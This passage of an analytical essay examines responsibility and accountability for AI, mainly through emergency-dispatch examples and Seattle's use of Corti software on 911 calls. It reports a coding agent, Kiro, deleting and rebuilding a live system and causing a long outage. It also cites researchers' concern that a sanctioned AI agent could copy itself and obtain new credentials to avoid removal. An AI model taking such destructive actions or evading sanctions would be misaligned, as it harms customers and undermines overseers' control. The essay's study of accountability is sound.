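In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, Michael Da Silva objects to both halves of the rule. He argues that requiring moral machines is too demanding, since they may be impossible to build. In the meantime, a ban would lead to avoidable deaths if amoral medical AI outperforms doctors, who also make many errors. Regulators can test such products and withdraw dangerous ones without first deciding whether they are moral agents.

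Suppose that call-takers miss 30 heart attacks in every 100,000 calls when working alone, and 20 when using amoral software. A city that waited for a moral machine would miss ten more heart attacks in every 100,000 calls than one that used the amoral software now. This would be a decisive objection to a rule that accepted only moral machines. But List would also allow the amoral software if someone took over responsibility for it, so Da Silva has to show that such transfers of responsibility are wrong too.

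Da Silva argues that such transfers of responsibility are unfair. They are supposed to cover harms for which nobody involved was fully responsible. If the law makes one of those people pay anyway, that person bears more responsibility than they deserve, just so that someone bears it. He adds that nobody is an obvious choice. The developer of a program that keeps learning after its sale cannot foresee every change, and the hospital that bought it may not notice them all. He finds only one version of the transfer plausible, in which the people who agreed to be responsible for a company answer for what its AI does. He says this is ordinary corporate responsibility and needs no special rule for AI.

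The charge of unfairness would be strong if liability implied blame, but someone can owe compensation without being to blame. A company that sells triage software can also insure itself, raise its prices or stay out of the market. The charge is stronger for a call-taker, who has none of these options. Da Silva considers the reply that liability is a fair condition for permission to create AI, and answers that we must still identify someone who could justifiably accept it. This seems manageable for a 911 centre, because the city and the developer sign a contract before the software goes live and can name that party in it. Da Silva is probably right that the result is familiar corporate responsibility, which makes List's rule less original but no worse for a victim's family.

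Da Silva suggests covering medical AI with no-fault insurance, which pays injured patients without making anyone liable. Such a scheme could support the widow of the man with the aching jaw, perhaps faster than a lawsuit would. But it would not oblige anyone to tell her why no ambulance came, so a city that chose insurance would have to create that duty separately.

### Does a moral agent need a mind?

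*From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey, 2014) describes the standard philosophical view of moral agents. They can reason and act with reference to right and wrong, others expect them to behave morally, and they are responsible for what they do. Most human adults qualify, while young children, animals and machines do not.

In 2004, Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders proposed a broader concept of moral agency. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) quotes their argument that something can be a moral agent without free will or mental states. Floridi and Sanders looked instead at whether a system acts with some autonomy and whether its actions can do good or harm. They called such machines accountable but not responsible, and did not conclude that people should blame them. By "accountable" they meant that people can identify a machine as the source of a harm and then modify, disconnect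 or delete it. This kind of accountability is much weaker than Bovens's, because the machine explains nothing to anyone.

The philosopher Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems belong to the moral world but are not moral agents because, unlike people, they do not form intentions freely. Two years earlier, she and Thomas Powers had called artefacts agents in a limited sense. A speed bump, unlike a pothole, slows cars because someone designed it to. Brey reports that they still assigned moral responsibility to the humans who gave the artefact its purpose, above all its designers. Brey prefers to call artefacts "moral factors", things that shape what people do and what happens to them without being agents.

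Much of this disagreement concerns the word "agent". Floridi and Sanders, Johnson, and Brey could all accept that triage software contributed to a death and that engineers should correct it. Brey's term, "factor", has a practical advantage for an inquiry, because people put a factor in place and the inquiry can then ask who they were.

The international relations scholar Toni Erskine (2024), in *AI and the future of IR*, accepts that states and companies can be moral agents and leaves open whether machines could ever become moral agents too. She argues that machines do not qualify yet because they lack "reflexive autonomy", the ability to evaluate and revise the instructions that guide them and to act for reasons of their own. The Phalanx, a naval weapon system, can find, track and fire at a target without human intervention, but it only reacts, and its goals remain those of its engineers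 and operators.

Current AI agents, which use language models to plan and carry out long tasks, weaken this contrast. Such an agent can criticise its own plan, abandon it and write itself new instructions. Its standards came from training, but a person's standards also come partly from upbringing. Anyone who denies that the machine's reasons are its own has to explain why training differs from upbringing. Johnson would point to human freedom. List replies that a system has free will, in a useful sense, if the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent with goals, real alternatives and control over its actions. He thinks this test makes free will in AI less far-fetched than people may expect.

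The table applies the various conditions to a simple triage program, which rates one call at a time, and to current AI agents.

| Condition | Simple triage program | Current AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs, goals and action | Only in a thin sense | Plausibly met, though some philosophers deny that the internal states are beliefs |
| Higher-order intentionality | Not met | Plausibly met in practice, since agents check and revise their own plans; whether they represent their own states accurately is disputed |
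| Knowledge of human life | Not met beyond the typed answers | Met in general, though an agent may lack the facts of a particular case |
| Moral judgement, and acting on it | Not met | Disputed |
| Control over choices | Very little | Met within the permissions that people grant; disputed beyond them |
| Reflexive autonomy | Not met | Disputed |

Moral judgement is especially hard to test because an AI agent that gives good moral reasons may only have learned what good reasons sound like. An examiner could check whether the agent's decisions change when the morally relevant facts change and stay the same when only the wording changes. A good result would make the agent more trustworthy, but Johnson could still deny that it had acted freely.

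### What would it mean to punish a dispatch program?

To be accountable in Bovens's sense, an agent that met all these conditions would also have to face consequences. In 2017, the European Parliament raised the idea of making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good the damage they cause. Hundreds of AI and robotics experts signed an open letter opposing the idea, as *Tool or Colleague?* recounts.

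Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, argue for a more flexible version of personhood, as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society assigns for its own purposes and can divide up. They consider it unhelpful to ask whether a machine really is a person. A society could let an AI system make contracts and pay damages without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

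Leibo and colleagues use the ship as a model for holding AI systems accountable. Under maritime law, a claimant can sue a ship itself, and if its owners do not appear and satisfy the claim, a court can have it sold to pay the judgment. The law allows this because owners may be far away or hidden behind shell companies. Leibo and colleagues expect the same problem with AI systems that keep running after their owners have died or that nobody can trace to an owner.

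The organisations that bought and supplied an ambulance service's dispatch program are usually known. Leibo and colleagues warn that even a known owner may escape liability by arguing that they did not control or foresee a particular decision. But lawmakers could reject that excuse without making the program a legal person. Ayres and Balkin propose that people should generally not be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent instead of a human one.

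Leibo and colleagues list four purposes of sanctions: deterrence, retribution, removing a faulty system and reform. These work very differently on a machine, such as a dispatch program.

A penalty can deter only those with something to lose. Leibo and colleagues suggest that AI agents could have money set aside in their name, much as a Roman slave owner could give a slave a separate fund for doing business. Suppose a city sets aside $2 million for its dispatch program, and a court takes $500,000 of it after a death. A program that only ranks calls has no representation of the fund, so it will rank the next call as before. The fine may still work, but only by worrying the city's officials. An AI agent that could plan around its balance might respond to the threat of losing money, though perhaps by avoiding risky calls or concealing mistakes.

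Retribution is the hardest purpose to achieve. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, whom List quotes, argues that we cannot hold a machine responsible because we cannot punish it. Leibo and colleagues mention the view that punishing a robot could still satisfy victims' need for justice. That would benefit the victims, but it would not show that the machine deserved punishment. Punishing the machine could also leave the people who chose it unexamined.

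A city can remove its dispatch program by switching it off, but this requires no finding of guilt. Removal may also harm the wrong people. If a city shuts the program down on a busy night without a replacement, callers will wait longer. Erskine uses the term "overspill" for the harm from dismantling an agent that others depend on. Removal can also be incomplete, because other cities may be running copies of the same program. Leibo and colleagues worry that an AI agent under sanction could copy itself and obtain new credentials, and they propose registers that would link a copy to its origin.

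Reform is the most useful of the four. Engineers can retrain the program on atypical heart attacks and test whether it now rates them correctly. For a simple program, however, "reform" just means repair. People have to decide what to change, pay for the work and check that the new version still rates other patients correctly, and each of them can be asked to justify what they did.

An automated system would also have difficulty apologising, because people who apologise admit a wrong, express regret and imply that they will try not to repeat it. A language model could write the widow a moving letter within seconds. But Dennett remarked, of HAL's professed enthusiasm for its mission, that a being able to mean such words must also be able not to mean them. Even if an AI agent meant its apology, it could keep the implied promise only while its operator preserved its memory and did not replace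 the model. By contrast, the fire chief can promise that the city will stop using the program for chest and jaw pain, and the council can check next year whether the chief kept that promise.

### Software that gives and demands accounts

A machine that cannot bear consequences may still be able to explain its decisions. In *Designing for Accountable Agents*, Stephen Cranefield and Nir Oren ask what software agents would need in order to give accounts of their actions and demand them from others. Their accountability process is much like the one Bovens describes, but it can end in a remedy, such as a better rule, as well as in a sanction.

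Their main example is a fictional earthquake. A human operator supervises robots and drones from several countries. One robot delivering supplies takes a detour to make way for another that is rescuing casualties. On the detour, it meets an obstacle missing from its map. The delivery is delayed by hours, and wounded people get much worse.

The operator asks the delivery robot why it did not take the direct route, asks the rescue robot why it was in the way, and accepts both answers. The operator then asks why the delivery robot did not request a new aerial map. The robot replies that its rules allow a request only when the mission is high priority and the map is at least a day old. This mission was high priority, but the map was two hours old. The operator lowers the minimum map age to one hour, sends a large drone with the supplies, and tells the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so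 they can fly more often.

A few days later, several mapping drones stop working. The operator's supervisor traces the failures to the postponed maintenance and finds that the operator had not consulted a technician. A new rule now requires consulting one.

In this story, the robots' explanations help the operator find a bad rule within one conversation, whereas investigators might have needed weeks to reconstruct it from damaged equipment. But the robots lose nothing when they receive new rules, and the only individual whose conduct the supervisor faults is a human. Cranefield and Oren do envisage sanctions for software agents, and they expect a rational agent to work harder on tasks where it might be sanctioned. Sanctions would have this effect only on an agent with goals they could set back, and a simple triage program has no such goals.

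Cranefield and Oren review Jonathan Fox's distinction between soft and hard accountability. An institution that can demand answers achieves soft accountability, while hard accountability also requires the power to impose sanctions or compensation. Software could plausibly contribute to soft accountability within a few years, at least in well-recorded tasks. For hard accountability, the consequences have to fall on someone who can pay, lose a position or change a policy.

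Even the soft form has unsolved problems. *Designing for Accountable Agents* sets out a research agenda and does not report a working system. An agent has to decide what to record before anyone knows what will go wrong. A full record may be too long for a human to study, while a summary may leave out what matters. Agents also need a way to distinguish bad luck from bad practice, or every failure could be blamed on chance. Cranefield and Oren suggest that language models could help with questioning and judgement, but they list hallucinations, meaning confident false statements, among the problems to solve first. They propose testing whether an agent's account soundly explains its observed behaviour. An emergency service should want such a test because a fluent but wrong explanation could end an inquiry too early.

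In the jaw-pain case, a well-designed program might show an inquiry which answers lowered the urgency rating, how many similar calls it had learned from, and what rating it would have given if the man had also been sweating. This information would help the inquiry. But the program could not justify the city's decision to buy it, because it did not make that decision, so the widow would have to ask the fire chief why the city bought it.

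## If the machine cannot answer, is anyone responsible?

The widow in the jaw-pain case could at least ask the fire chief why the city bought its triage program. Some philosophers doubt that such questions always lead to a responsible person. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), where he argued that when machines learn, sometimes nobody has enough control over them to answer for what they do.

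Suppose a dispatch program decides where idle ambulances wait and learns from each week's calls. During a week-long festival, it moves most of them to the fairground. The morning after the festival ends, a woman across the city has a severe asthma attack, and the nearest free ambulance is still at the fairground. It takes 25 minutes to reach her instead of the usual eight, and she dies. Matthias used a similar example with lower stakes, in which a lift system that adapts to traffic in an office tower strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour.

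His argument runs as follows.

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if they know the relevant facts and have enough control to choose a different outcome.
2. With an ordinary machine, someone has that control. The manual describes what the machine will do, so the operator answers for it when it works as described, and the manufacturer when it does not. If a candle burns down a house, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.
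3. A learning machine changes its own rules during use. The manufacturer cannot predict what it will do in a particular case, and no manual can tell the operator.
4. Neither of them therefore has enough control to be justly responsible for what the machine does in that case.
5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

Matthias concluded that a growing number of harms will have nobody who is justly responsible for them.

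*Instrumental Robots* (Köhler, 2020) defines the gap more exactly, using the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich's term "minimal agent". Minimal agents, such as animals and young children, can pursue goals but lack the capacities that responsibility requires. A responsibility gap exists when a minimal agent does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who had done the same thing would be. This definition excludes floods, which are not agents, and delays that would have been nobody's fault under a human dispatcher, such as those that occur because every ambulance is busy. The asthma case meets this part of the definition, because a human dispatcher who left the ambulances at an empty fairground on Monday would have had to account for that decision.

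*Responsibility Gaps* describes the problem as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories can assign and how much people strongly intuit there is. The theories or the intuitions might be wrong. The asthma patient's family, for example, may be mistaken even if they feel certain that somebody is to blame.

### Does unpredictability excuse anyone?

Matthias's argument is weakest where it moves from "nobody could predict this" to "nobody is responsible for this". Nyholm (2017) gives a counterexample in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*. Someone who chooses to use equipment run by a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous, can be responsible for the harm it causes even though they cannot predict or control what it will do.

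The fire chief controlled whether the city's callers faced the risk of a 25-minute wait, though not which caller would wait that long that Monday. Suppose trials had shown that the program would dangerously delay one call in 20,000, in a city that receives 100,000 calls a year. The chief could have expected about five such delays a year without knowing who the victims would be. If the old way of placing ambulances caused twelve a year, the chief may have been right to adopt the program. But the chief still has to give that justification, which nobody would owe if there were a complete responsibility gap.

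Matthias thought that statistics of this kind do not help, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance is no guarantee against an error. He was right that such figures give nobody control over a single decision, but people are often held responsible for risks without controlling the details. A driver who sets out with worn brakes, for example, does not control which pedestrian steps into the road. Matthias also allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, but he set this aside as a different point. For an ambulance service, it is the most important point, because people did control the decision to sell or buy the system.

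Another of Matthias's examples also weakens his argument. In it, a program looks for lung cancer in tissue samples where no senior pathologist is available. Its designers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms. Matthias concluded that the programmer had done everything possible and was not responsible for the false alarms. But the programmer chose which kind of error patients would suffer. That choice was probably a good one, but a patient who spent months in needless fear could still reasonably ask who made it and why.

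Unpredictability is a better excuse when people did not know about the risk. If the developer told the city that the program stopped learning after installation, the chief has a good excuse but the developer does not. If both tested the program carefully and no reasonable test would have revealed the problem, perhaps neither deserves blame. Matthias's gap remains in such cases, but they are much rarer than cases in which nobody predicted the particular error.

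Many systems also do not learn in the way that worried Matthias. Developers of most current language models release each version with fixed weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they can test the same version that the customer will use. They still cannot tell what the model knows by reading those numbers, a difficulty Matthias described for neural networks in general, so they have to use tests to infer what it will do. That makes testing more important and a developer who skipped it harder to excuse.

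### Four gaps behind one late ambulance

Matthias was concerned with blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that blame is only one of at least four kinds of responsibility that AI can weaken, and that non-learning systems can weaken them too. The case of the late ambulance could involve all four kinds.

A culpability gap exists when nobody can fairly be blamed for a wrong. The developer tested the program, the city trained its staff, a traffic company supplied accurate data, and the dispatcher had forty other calls to watch. Each has a valid excuse, but together they caused a delay that one competent person would have avoided. Large bureaucracies created such gaps long before AI did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can rely on an excuse will take less care, that fewer victims will receive compensation, and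 that the public will look for a scapegoat.

Moral accountability is the everyday expectation that people can explain their actions to each other. The dead woman's brother phones the dispatcher to ask why the ambulance that usually waited near his sister's flat had gone to the fairground. He is not accusing her of anything. She would like to tell him but cannot, because the program gave her a location without a reason. This is a gap in moral accountability, even if everyone agrees that she did nothing wrong.

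A public accountability gap opens when the city council summons the fire chief to explain how ambulances are placed, and the chief knows only that the developer's analysts chose the formula, which the developer treats as a trade secret. Officials who dealt directly with citizens once made many such choices, but software moves much of this discretion to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies that voters cannot question. Even if the formula is simple enough to fit on a page, the council learns no more than it would from an opaque neural network if the developer keeps it secret.

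Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm before it happens. People may fail to meet this duty because they do not know they have it, or because they lack the training and support to carry it out. The developer's engineers may believe that their job is to reduce the average response time and that rare long delays are the city's concern. A dispatch supervisor may know that she should correct a bad placement, but nobody has shown her how, and her manager complains whenever staff depart from the program's choices.

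Closing one of these gaps can leave the others open. Software that explains its placements would help the dispatcher answer the brother, but it would not make the engineers care about rare delays. The culpability gap is the hardest to close fairly, because a rule cannot make a blameless person blameworthy.

### Why nobody steps forward

Even when someone is to blame, that person may never have to answer for the harm. In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in societies that depend on computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-authored, revisited them for systems that learn from data. Her original analysis drew on the philosopher Joel Feinberg, who held that a person is to blame for a harm only if they caused it and were at fault in doing so. Each barrier makes causation or fault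 harder to establish, or separates blame from its consequences. The last column gives invented examples of what the asthma patient's family might hear.

| Barrier | What it does | A typical reply |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | Hides who caused the harm, because many people contributed | "We only supplied the traffic data." |
| Bugs | Hides the fault, by treating errors as an unavoidable part of software | "No program is perfect." |
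| The computer as scapegoat | Hides the people involved, by blaming a machine | "The system placed the ambulance." |
| Ownership without liability | Lets a company own and profit from software while disclaiming the harm it does | "The licence excludes losses from delay." |

*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a report on drone swarms for disaster response, describes how people pass responsibility to one another. Designers say they built only an early framework, and data scientists say they only selected the best metrics. Quality assurance staff say the system met every requirement, managers say they relied on expert advice, and operators say the system acted autonomously. All of these statements may be true, so an inquiry that lets each person choose which question to answer will collect accurate answers without finding out why, for example, an ambulance was late.

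The excuse about bugs changes when software learns from data. An engineer who inspects the dispatch program may find no faulty line of code, because the program did what its training led it to do. Cooper and colleagues connect accountability here with robustness, or whether a model behaves as expected in both ordinary and unusual conditions. To test this, developers must first say what they expect. Monday's delay would clearly count as a failure if the developer had promised that ambulances would return to their normal positions within six hours of a large event. Without such a promise, the developer can call the delay normal adaptation.

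Cooper and colleagues also combine Nissenbaum's view with Bovens's account of the actor and the forum. People who are to blame should almost always have to answer, but a society may also require answers from others, for instance because they have money or can explain the system. Matthias's argument therefore matters much less in practice, because the city can name someone to explain the late ambulance even if nobody deserves blame.

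### Supervisors, users and bridges

Nyholm objects to the idea of a responsibility gap mainly because it treats machines as more independent than they are. He accepts that automated cars and military robots are agents of a kind, since they pursue goals and follow rules. But humans set those goals, watch the results, and can stop or update the machines. He compares this to a bank robbery in which a child carries the gun and does most of the work, but the adult supervising the child is responsible.

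Nyholm suggests finding the responsible humans by asking questions such as who supervises the machine, who can stop it, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it, and who broadly understands how it works. In the asthma case, the answers are different people. The dispatcher supervised the program, but only the fire chief could switch it off. The developer may have known from other cities that it adapts slowly after festivals. Nyholm admits that dividing responsibility among such people is difficult and does not try to settle how to do it.

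In 2016, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and the company accepted some responsibility. When a man died in a Tesla on autopilot the same year, Tesla stressed that the customer is always in control. Both companies promised to improve their systems. Nyholm thinks their different responses can be reasonable if Google's engineers were supervising their car and Tesla's driver was supervising his. But a company also has an interest in describing its customer as the supervisor.

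Matthias had already argued that people sometimes cannot supervise a machine, because it has more information than they do or works too fast. Nyholm's reply is therefore stronger for decisions that people can review over weeks than for a single placement on a busy morning. Nyholm accepts that a real gap in responsibility could appear if humans lost control of a machine altogether.

Köhler agrees with Nyholm that current AI acts under supervision, but denies that people and machines act together in the sense that matters. He compares AI to an animal that someone uses for a purpose. The user is responsible because they used the animal, and explaining why requires no theory of teamwork. This account is simpler than Nyholm's, and it avoids suggesting that a dispatch program is a junior partner who shares responsibility. But an inquiry would still have to decide who the user was, since the dispatcher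 used the program to send an ambulance and the city used it to run a service with fewer vehicles.

Other sceptics accept that nobody may be to blame and deny that this is a problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss one such argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges and buildings sometimes collapse even though nobody is to blame. Society accepts this if everyone took reasonable precautions. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms, provided that it reduces both the total risk and the risk to each person, and that its makers keep failures as rare as technically feasible.

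Simpson and Müller's condition about each person matters for ambulances because a program might cut the average response time by a minute while leaving one distant district much worse off. The average would conceal this. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some culpability gaps are acceptable, but object that Simpson and Müller assume what they need to show. Engineers have settled standards of care for bridges, but it is disputed whether anyone can set similar standards for AI, whose behaviour may be harder to foresee and depends on several companies. Until a city can say what careful use of a dispatch program involves, it cannot show that a death would have happened despite such care.

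### Can someone volunteer?

If nobody is already responsible, perhaps someone can become responsible by agreeing to it. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever an autonomous military robot does. Kiener (2022), in *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, describes this as accepting liability to blame and punishment in advance, and rejects the proposal.

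Kiener proposes that people take on answerability instead. A person can become morally answerable for harm caused by an AI system by declaring that they are, much as a patient can permit an operation by consenting to it. They can do this before the system is used or after it has caused harm. A fire chief could tell the asthma patient's family, "I will answer for this", and would then owe them an explanation even if the chief had done nothing wrong.

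This suits an emergency service better than the blank cheque does. Punishing a chief for a delay that nobody could have prevented seems unfair, and few sensible people would take the job on those terms. It is reasonable to ask the chief to find out what happened and explain it. But a family should not have to depend on a volunteer to do this, and a volunteer may be unable to get the facts from the developer. A city can avoid both problems by making answerability a condition of the chief's job and requiring the developer to cooperate.

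### Laundering a decision through software

The gap described so far arises by accident, but organisations may also find it useful. In *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, Rubel, Castro and Pham use "agency laundering" to mean obscuring one's own part in a decision by passing it through something else, much as a criminal passes illicit cash through a legitimate business.

Their simplest example involves no computer. The head of a university department wants to abolish a subject and has the power to do so, but does not want to face the angry colleagues who teach it. The head therefore appoints a committee, choosing members who are certain to abolish it. When the colleagues complain, the head tells them that the committee decided. An organisation launders its agency, on their definition, when all of the following hold:

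- it is morally responsible for some area
- it gives another person, process or system a causal role in that area
- it presents that person, process or system as neutral, reliable or otherwise suitable
- it thereby obscures how far its own actions caused the result
- as a result, it fails to account properly for something it is responsible for

Suppose a city wants to save money by closing an ambulance station in a poor district. It buys a program to optimise its stations and tells the developer to give little weight to the longest waits. The program recommends closing that station, and the mayor announces that an objective analysis found the station unnecessary. The residents should then be asking who chose the weights, but they may spend months arguing about the program's accuracy instead.

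The last condition separates laundering from honest delegation. If the head of department had appointed a committee out of a real commitment to shared decisions, the head would have to account only for that choice. Similarly, the mayor could publish and defend the weights and accept the program's recommendation without laundering anything. Simply blaming the computer doesn't count as laundering either. Rubel, Castro and Pham regard laundering as more insidious than a plain denial because it prevents people from seeing what they should ask.

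They find a public example in Houston, where the school district used a statistical system to identify and dismiss ineffective teachers. The district argued that the system reliably measured students' progress, but progress depends on much besides the teacher, so a teacher dismissed over a low score received a faulty explanation. By contrast, they think the Wisconsin Supreme Court avoided laundering in a case about software that predicts reoffending. The court allowed judges to consider the score but required them to give independent reasons for their sentences, so the judges still had to account for their decisions.

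Rubel, Castro and Pham's most important point about the responsibility gap is that claiming one exists can itself be a way to launder agency. Matthias imagined a robotic pet that learns to gallop and injures a child, leaving nobody clearly responsible. They ask readers to suppose that the manufacturer sold the pet without fully testing whether it could knock a toddler over. If the manufacturer then explained that machine learning is opaque and that nobody could have foreseen the injury, it would be hiding its own decision to sell the pet. They leave open whether real gaps exist. When an inquiry hears a claim that there is a gap, it should first look for the decisions that people made before the harm.

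### Does calling a system "autonomous" deflect responsibility?

Laundering responsibility through a machine is easier if people already think the machine makes the decisions. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue in *The accountability vacuum* that the word "autonomous" encourages this view. Engineers use it for a system that works without a human prompt at each step. In Kant's moral philosophy, an autonomous being gives itself moral laws and is responsible for following them. Medsker and Virmani think people slide from the engineers' meaning to Kant's, and that an organisation can then present "autonomous behaviour" as a complete explanation of a failure.

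Medsker and Virmani's clearest case is Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity for which it was not responsible. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and awarded Moffatt C$812. The airline did attempt the deflection that Medsker and Virmani describe, but it failed as soon as someone with authority examined it. They reply that Moffatt had unusual advantages, since the harm was small and distinct, the cause was simple, and a suitable tribunal existed.

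Another of their cases fits the argument less well. In December 2025, Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a defect in a cloud service, deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage for customers in mainland China. Amazon attributed the outage to "user error", saying an engineer's permissions had been too broad. Medsker and Virmani object that this put the blame on a person who could not have interrupted the agent, a pattern known as the moral crumple zone. The objection is reasonable, but Amazon blamed a human mistake rather than the agent's autonomy. Its explanation left out the decision to let an agent delete a live system without a second person's approval. Organisations can therefore deflect responsibility whether or not they describe the machine as an agent.

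Medsker and Virmani recommend that whenever a report attributes an incident to autonomous behaviour, it should also state which human decisions made that behaviour possible. A report on the late ambulance might read, "The system autonomously repositioned the vehicle." A more useful sentence would be, "In March, the fire chief allowed the program to move idle ambulances without a dispatcher's approval." Both sentences can be true, but the council can learn whom to call and what to ask only from the second.

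### Do people blame machines that seem like agents?

Experiments can test whether the language of agency shifts blame. In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable for the harm it causes?* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2012), one of the few that did not rely on imagined cases, 40 students played a game with a humanoid robot called Robovie. The robot wrongly told each student that they had scored too low to win a $20 prize. In interviews afterwards, 65% held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. They held it less accountable than they would have held a human, but more than a vending machine. The study shows that people can still blame a machine after interacting with one in person, although losing $20 is a far smaller harm than losing a relative.

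People can hold a machine responsible even if it has no face. Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked people about a driver whose car had a warning system. Some read that the system used AI, and others that it was purely mechanical. Participants regarded both systems as tools, but they divided responsibility between driver and system only when the system used AI. The label "AI" can therefore affect judgements of responsibility even when people consider the device only a tool. However, the AI received more credit when the driver avoided an accident than blame when the driver did not, which is less encouraging for a city that hopes to blame its software for failures.

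In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, Joo (2024) tested more directly how seeing a mind in an AI affects blame. The first of three studies measured how much mind people saw in the AI systems in scenarios inspired by real events, and the other two manipulated it experimentally. People who saw more of a mind in an AI system blamed it more for wrongdoing. Joo also examined whether they blamed the humans less, especially the company involved. That question matters more for accountability, because someone who starts blaming the dispatch program may still blame the city just as much.

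Other results point in the opposite direction. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad et al., 2020), participants judged fatal crashes in which a human and a machine shared control of a car. When only one of them made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both made errors, participants blamed the machine less than the human. If the same holds for ambulance dispatch, the public may blame the dispatcher too readily and be too slow to question the software, even when the software plainly failed.

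These experiments suggest that people blame machines, and that seeing a mind in a machine increases that blame. They give much weaker support to the claim that describing a system as an agent lets its owners escape blame. Shared control seems to expose the nearest human to blame, who is seldom the person who bought or built the system.

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, short descriptions that participants read before rating how much each party is to blame. This format limits what the evidence can show about accountability. Asking participants how much blame the AI deserves suggests that it can be blamed, and a participant who gives it four points out of seven may only mean that it helped cause the harm. The vignette also supplies the facts, such as who made an error. Investigators in a real inquiry spend most of their effort establishing such facts, which the parties may dispute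 or conceal. Judges, unlike these participants, apply legal rules, hear opposing arguments and must give reasons, as the tribunal did when it dismissed Air Canada's theory.

A more relevant experiment would give two groups of mock council members the same file on a late ambulance, changing only the wording of the incident report. One group would read that "the system decided" where the ambulance should wait, and the other would read the name of the official who approved that use of the program. Researchers could then count the questions each group asked about the purchase, the settings and the tests, and note whom each group wanted to summon.

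## What happened when Seattle put AI on its 911 medical calls?

Seattle's city council has had to question the fire department about its use of AI on medical 911 calls. Since December 2023, a program from the Danish company Corti has analysed these calls as they happen. It prompts dispatchers to transfer some callers to a nurse in Texas instead of sending an ambulance right away. Most residents could first learn of the program on 14 June 2026, when The Seattle Times published *Seattle uses AI to help triage, divert 911 medical calls* (Beekman, 2026).

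### The agreement and the warning of 2019

Corti first tested whether its software could detect the symptoms of cardiac arrest in Seattle's calls. Danish research had found that the software detected cardiac arrest faster than dispatchers but raised more false alarms, and researchers in Copenhagen also tested the alerts in a trial. In 2019 the fire department and Corti signed a data-sharing agreement. It described an application that would analyse voices and intonation and train itself on real calls. The agreement described access to 911 calls as "critical" for this.

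In the same year, a technology officer in the city government sent the department a memo warning about the experiment. She knew of research showing that AI could repeat or worsen racial and gender bias, and she worried about its effect on life-or-death decisions, according to The Daily Chronicle's *Internal report raised concerns about AI use on Seattle 911 calls* (2026). The memo also mentioned accents and disabilities, according to FireRescue1's *Tech officer* (2026). She recommended ways to reduce the risks, including a plan for sharing details with the public. The department apparently did almost nothing in response, and the memo became public only in November 2026.

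Accents matter because the software works from speech. Bender and Muldowney, who write a newsletter criticising exaggerated claims about AI, object that speech processing can fail for people with accents or disabilities and for callers in distress. If a program misses the words "can't breathe" because a frightened man says them with a strong accent, the rest of his call may sound minor. The memo does not prove that this has happened in Seattle, but it means the department cannot say that nobody foresaw the risk.

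At first, the risk to callers was small. The department rebuilt its call-taking around custom Corti software, but Assistant Chief Chris Lombard told Beekman that the department initially used the AI only to review completed calls. Staff have time to check only a small percentage of calls, while the AI can check many more to see whether dispatchers asked the right questions. An error in such a review might be unfair to a dispatcher, but it comes too late to affect the patient.

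Corti's chief executive has given a different impression. He wrote that AI had been part of dispatch in cities like Seattle since 2019 and provided "real-time, data-driven support", though he may have meant the call-taking software in general. The contracts might show which account is right, but fire officials could not describe their current contracts with Corti when Beekman asked.

### The nurse line and the death of Pamela Hogan

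In 2022, before any live prompts, the department started transferring callers with minor problems to a nurse line. American Medical Response (AMR), which provides most of the city's basic ambulance transport, runs the line from Texas. The nurses can give advice, arrange a virtual appointment, send the caller to a clinic by Uber or order an ambulance. Fire Chief Harold Scoggins defended the line as a way to relieve a busy service with a limited number of vehicles. That aim is reasonable, because an ambulance taking someone with a sprained wrist to hospital is unavailable for a cardiac arrest.

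The department also changed AMR's contract that year, as Beekman reported in *Seattle officials question FD over ambulance contractor, AI-assisted 911 triage*. AMR had generally faced penalties if its ambulances arrived late. The new terms exempted ambulances ordered by the nurses from the time standards, and the city stopped tracking how long they took to arrive. Some other cities with nurse lines have kept both the standards and the tracking.

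Pamela Hogan, a 71-year-old retiree, called 911 in 2022 and was put through to the nurse line. She waited more than ten hours for an ambulance and called back several times. She never received care and was later found dead in her apartment. AMR's contract allowed a wait that long. Her estate sued the city and AMR for wrongful death, and AMR settled in the summer of 2026. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), which is not a news outlet, reports that the city had already been dismissed from the case.

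Hogan's wait came before the live prompts began, so they cannot have sent her to the nurse line. OECD's *Seattle Fire Department Secretly Uses AI to Triage 911 Calls* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a public database of AI incidents, obscures this by stating that Corti's software contributed to delayed responses and "at least one wrongful death lawsuit". An investigator who relied on the entry might search Hogan's call for a faulty prompt, find none, and conclude that the city had nothing to explain. But the change to the contract, which people made and wrote down, does need explaining.

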